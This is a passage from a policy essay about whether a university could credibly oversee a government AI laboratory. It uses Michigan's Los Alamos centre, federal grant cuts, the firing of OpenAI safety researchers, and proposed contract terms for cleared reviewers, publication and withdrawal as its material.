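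Rohde, a historian at Michigan, makes the most detailed academic case against the centre. She points out that the university began running a similar operation in 1946, the Willow Run Laboratories, where several hundred staff did mostly classified research for the military at an airport about 15 miles from Ann Arbor. In the 1950s a faculty committee could not agree on "any basic justification" for the weapons work but kept it for the money. The university then offered professors $250,000 from an Army surveillance project for related basic research, and psychologists and philosophers described their work in terms of combat surveillance to qualify. The regents cut ties with the laboratories in 1972.

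The philosophers' applications show that money changed how professors described their research, though some may have done the same work anyway. Rohde's point about oversight is stronger. A committee of university officials with clearances reviewed Willow Run's contracts and results. For the new centre, Michigan officials admit they will probably not know what Los Alamos is running on its computers.

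The University of Michigan's *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection* (2026) revised the membership of the committee that manages the university's access to classified information. All seven members must hold or obtain Top Secret clearances. They include the chair and vice-chair of the board of regents, but no seat is reserved for the faculty's representatives. Regents without a clearance are not allowed to see classified information the university holds, so most of the board could be voting on a partnership without being able to examine its main work.

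Michigan benefits from working with Los Alamos. The university says it holds $40 million in research contracts with the laboratory, and that Los Alamos has published more papers with Michigan than with any other university since 2017. The University of California has helped run Los Alamos throughout that time. Even if California's campuses were counted separately, a university can evidently collaborate closely with a national laboratory without operating it.

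As of late November 2026, the regents had approved the centre but construction had not begun. The university expects to finish environmental studies in March 2027 and start building late that year. It had planned to open the centre in 2030, but Giella reports that it is now due to open in 2031. State legislators have proposed cancelling the $100 million grant, and the township's lawyer has promised to use every legal means to stop the project.

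A government AI laboratory would need far more electricity than Michigan's centre, so its operator, whether a university or a company, should expect similar local opposition. But a university that advertised cancer research while most of the computers were used for secret work would also risk its reputation for honesty, which was the reason for involving it.

### Federal money as a threat

A university can protect a laboratory from its sponsor only if it can risk displeasing that sponsor. In 1996 the University of California's laboratory council argued that the university was too large and prestigious to depend on its management fee. That was probably true, but the government has since shown that it can threaten a university's other funding.

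In the summer of 2025 the federal government suspended about $584 million in research grants to UCLA, which it accused of tolerating antisemitism, and then asked the University of California for more than $1 billion to settle. Rita Lin, a federal judge, ordered the grants restored, and in November she barred the government from using funding cuts to coerce the university. Researchers, faculty associations and unions at the university had brought the cases, not the Regents. Harvard sued in its own name after losing more than $2 billion in grants, and won the first ruling that September. Columbia agreed to pay more than $200 million and recovered most of its funding.

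James Milliken, the University of California's president, said in 2025 that the university received $5.7 billion a year in federal research money, along with larger sums for its hospitals. That research money is about 150 times what the university recently earned in a year from the two weapons laboratories. If the university defended an AI researcher who had embarrassed the White House, officials could retaliate by cutting funds for cancer research in Los Angeles. The Regents might reasonably decide not to defend the researcher because of that risk.

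The courts protected the universities, at least at first, and a judge might do so again. But a lawsuit takes months, and administrators who have just recovered their grants have good reason to avoid another fight. A university's size, which the council considered a protection, may be a weakness here. An independent institute with no hospitals or students would have less to lose, although the government could still end its contract.

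### Dissent at a company

The AI companies do not offer dissenters dependable protection either. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

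The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the relevant messages belong to OpenAI. A company has to be able to punish people who leak its secrets, but it also has an interest in calling an unwelcome disclosure a leak. The weapons laboratories had the same problem with classified information. James Doyle, who had written against nuclear deterrence, lost his job at Los Alamos after officials decided that an article they had cleared was classified.

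The University of California treated Roy Woodruff, the critic of the X-ray laser, somewhat better, since he kept his job and eventually returned to a senior post. But Walter Kohn, the physicist on the faculty's 1989 committee, told Clemmitt that there were "flagrant cases" in which the university's laboratories had denied freedom of expression. A few well-known disputes cannot show whether a university or a company punishes dissenters more often. In all of them, the employer or the government decided whether the employee had broken the rules. A university would need to change that to protect dissenters better.

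### What the contract would have to say

The university could not vouch for an AI laboratory without knowing what happened there, so the contract should provide for faculty reviewers with clearances. Willow Run is one precedent. Another is the University of California, which used to obtain high-level clearances for the professors and outsiders on its laboratory advisory committees, and occasionally for members of Academic Senate committees. Reviewers at an AI laboratory would need to see the models, the test results and the briefings that managers gave to officials. The faculty should choose the reviewers, excluding anyone who had worked for the laboratory or hoped to. Each year the reviewers would publish an unclassified statement on whether the laboratory had described its models honestly. The government would have to give clearances to some of its critics and accept that they might contradict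 it in public.

A right to publish safety findings would matter most to people outside the laboratory. The government could have a fixed period, such as 90 days, to identify and remove classified details, but it could not suppress a finding for being embarrassing. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy already accepts this kind of review, which it distinguishes from a sponsor's power of approval. Officials could no longer delay bad news indefinitely or withhold it under vague labels such as "sensitive". The contract should also protect authors from punishment if officials cleared an article and later changed their minds.

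Staff would need grievance hearings before someone employed by neither the laboratory nor the government, much like the independent hearing officer Livermore once had. That officer would probably have limited power over security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, so the government would be unlikely to let a hearing officer restore a clearance. The government could still agree to let the officer investigate whether managers had started a clearance case in retaliation, and to keep paying the employee for unclassified work in the meantime. Under those terms, it could no longer end a critic's career simply by withdrawing a clearance.

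A say over the programme is the hardest contract term to justify. Elected officials should decide whether the country builds a particular AI system, and DOE had good reasons to keep university overseers out of decisions about warheads. But choices about training and testing affect whether a model is safe as well as what it is for. The contract could let the university delay a training run or a release until the laboratory had completed agreed safety tests, and require the responsible official to override any further objection in writing. The government would keep the final decision, but it would move more slowly and could not later deny that the university had objected. Officials who believed they were in a race with China would probably resist even this.

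Finally, the university would need a right to withdraw that it could use in practice. The University of California's old contracts required it to give two years' notice, and an AI laboratory could train several generations of models in that time. Six months' notice would be more useful, though the government would then need another operator ready to take over. The university would also need protection for its other federal grants if it withdrew. A single department could not promise this for the whole government, so Congress would have to write it into law.

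The work would continue if the university left, because the government would own the computers and the weights and could transfer most of the staff to a new operator, as it has at other laboratories. But by leaving, the university would warn the public that it no longer vouched for the laboratory. Officials who wanted to keep the university's name would therefore have a reason to listen to it before it left.
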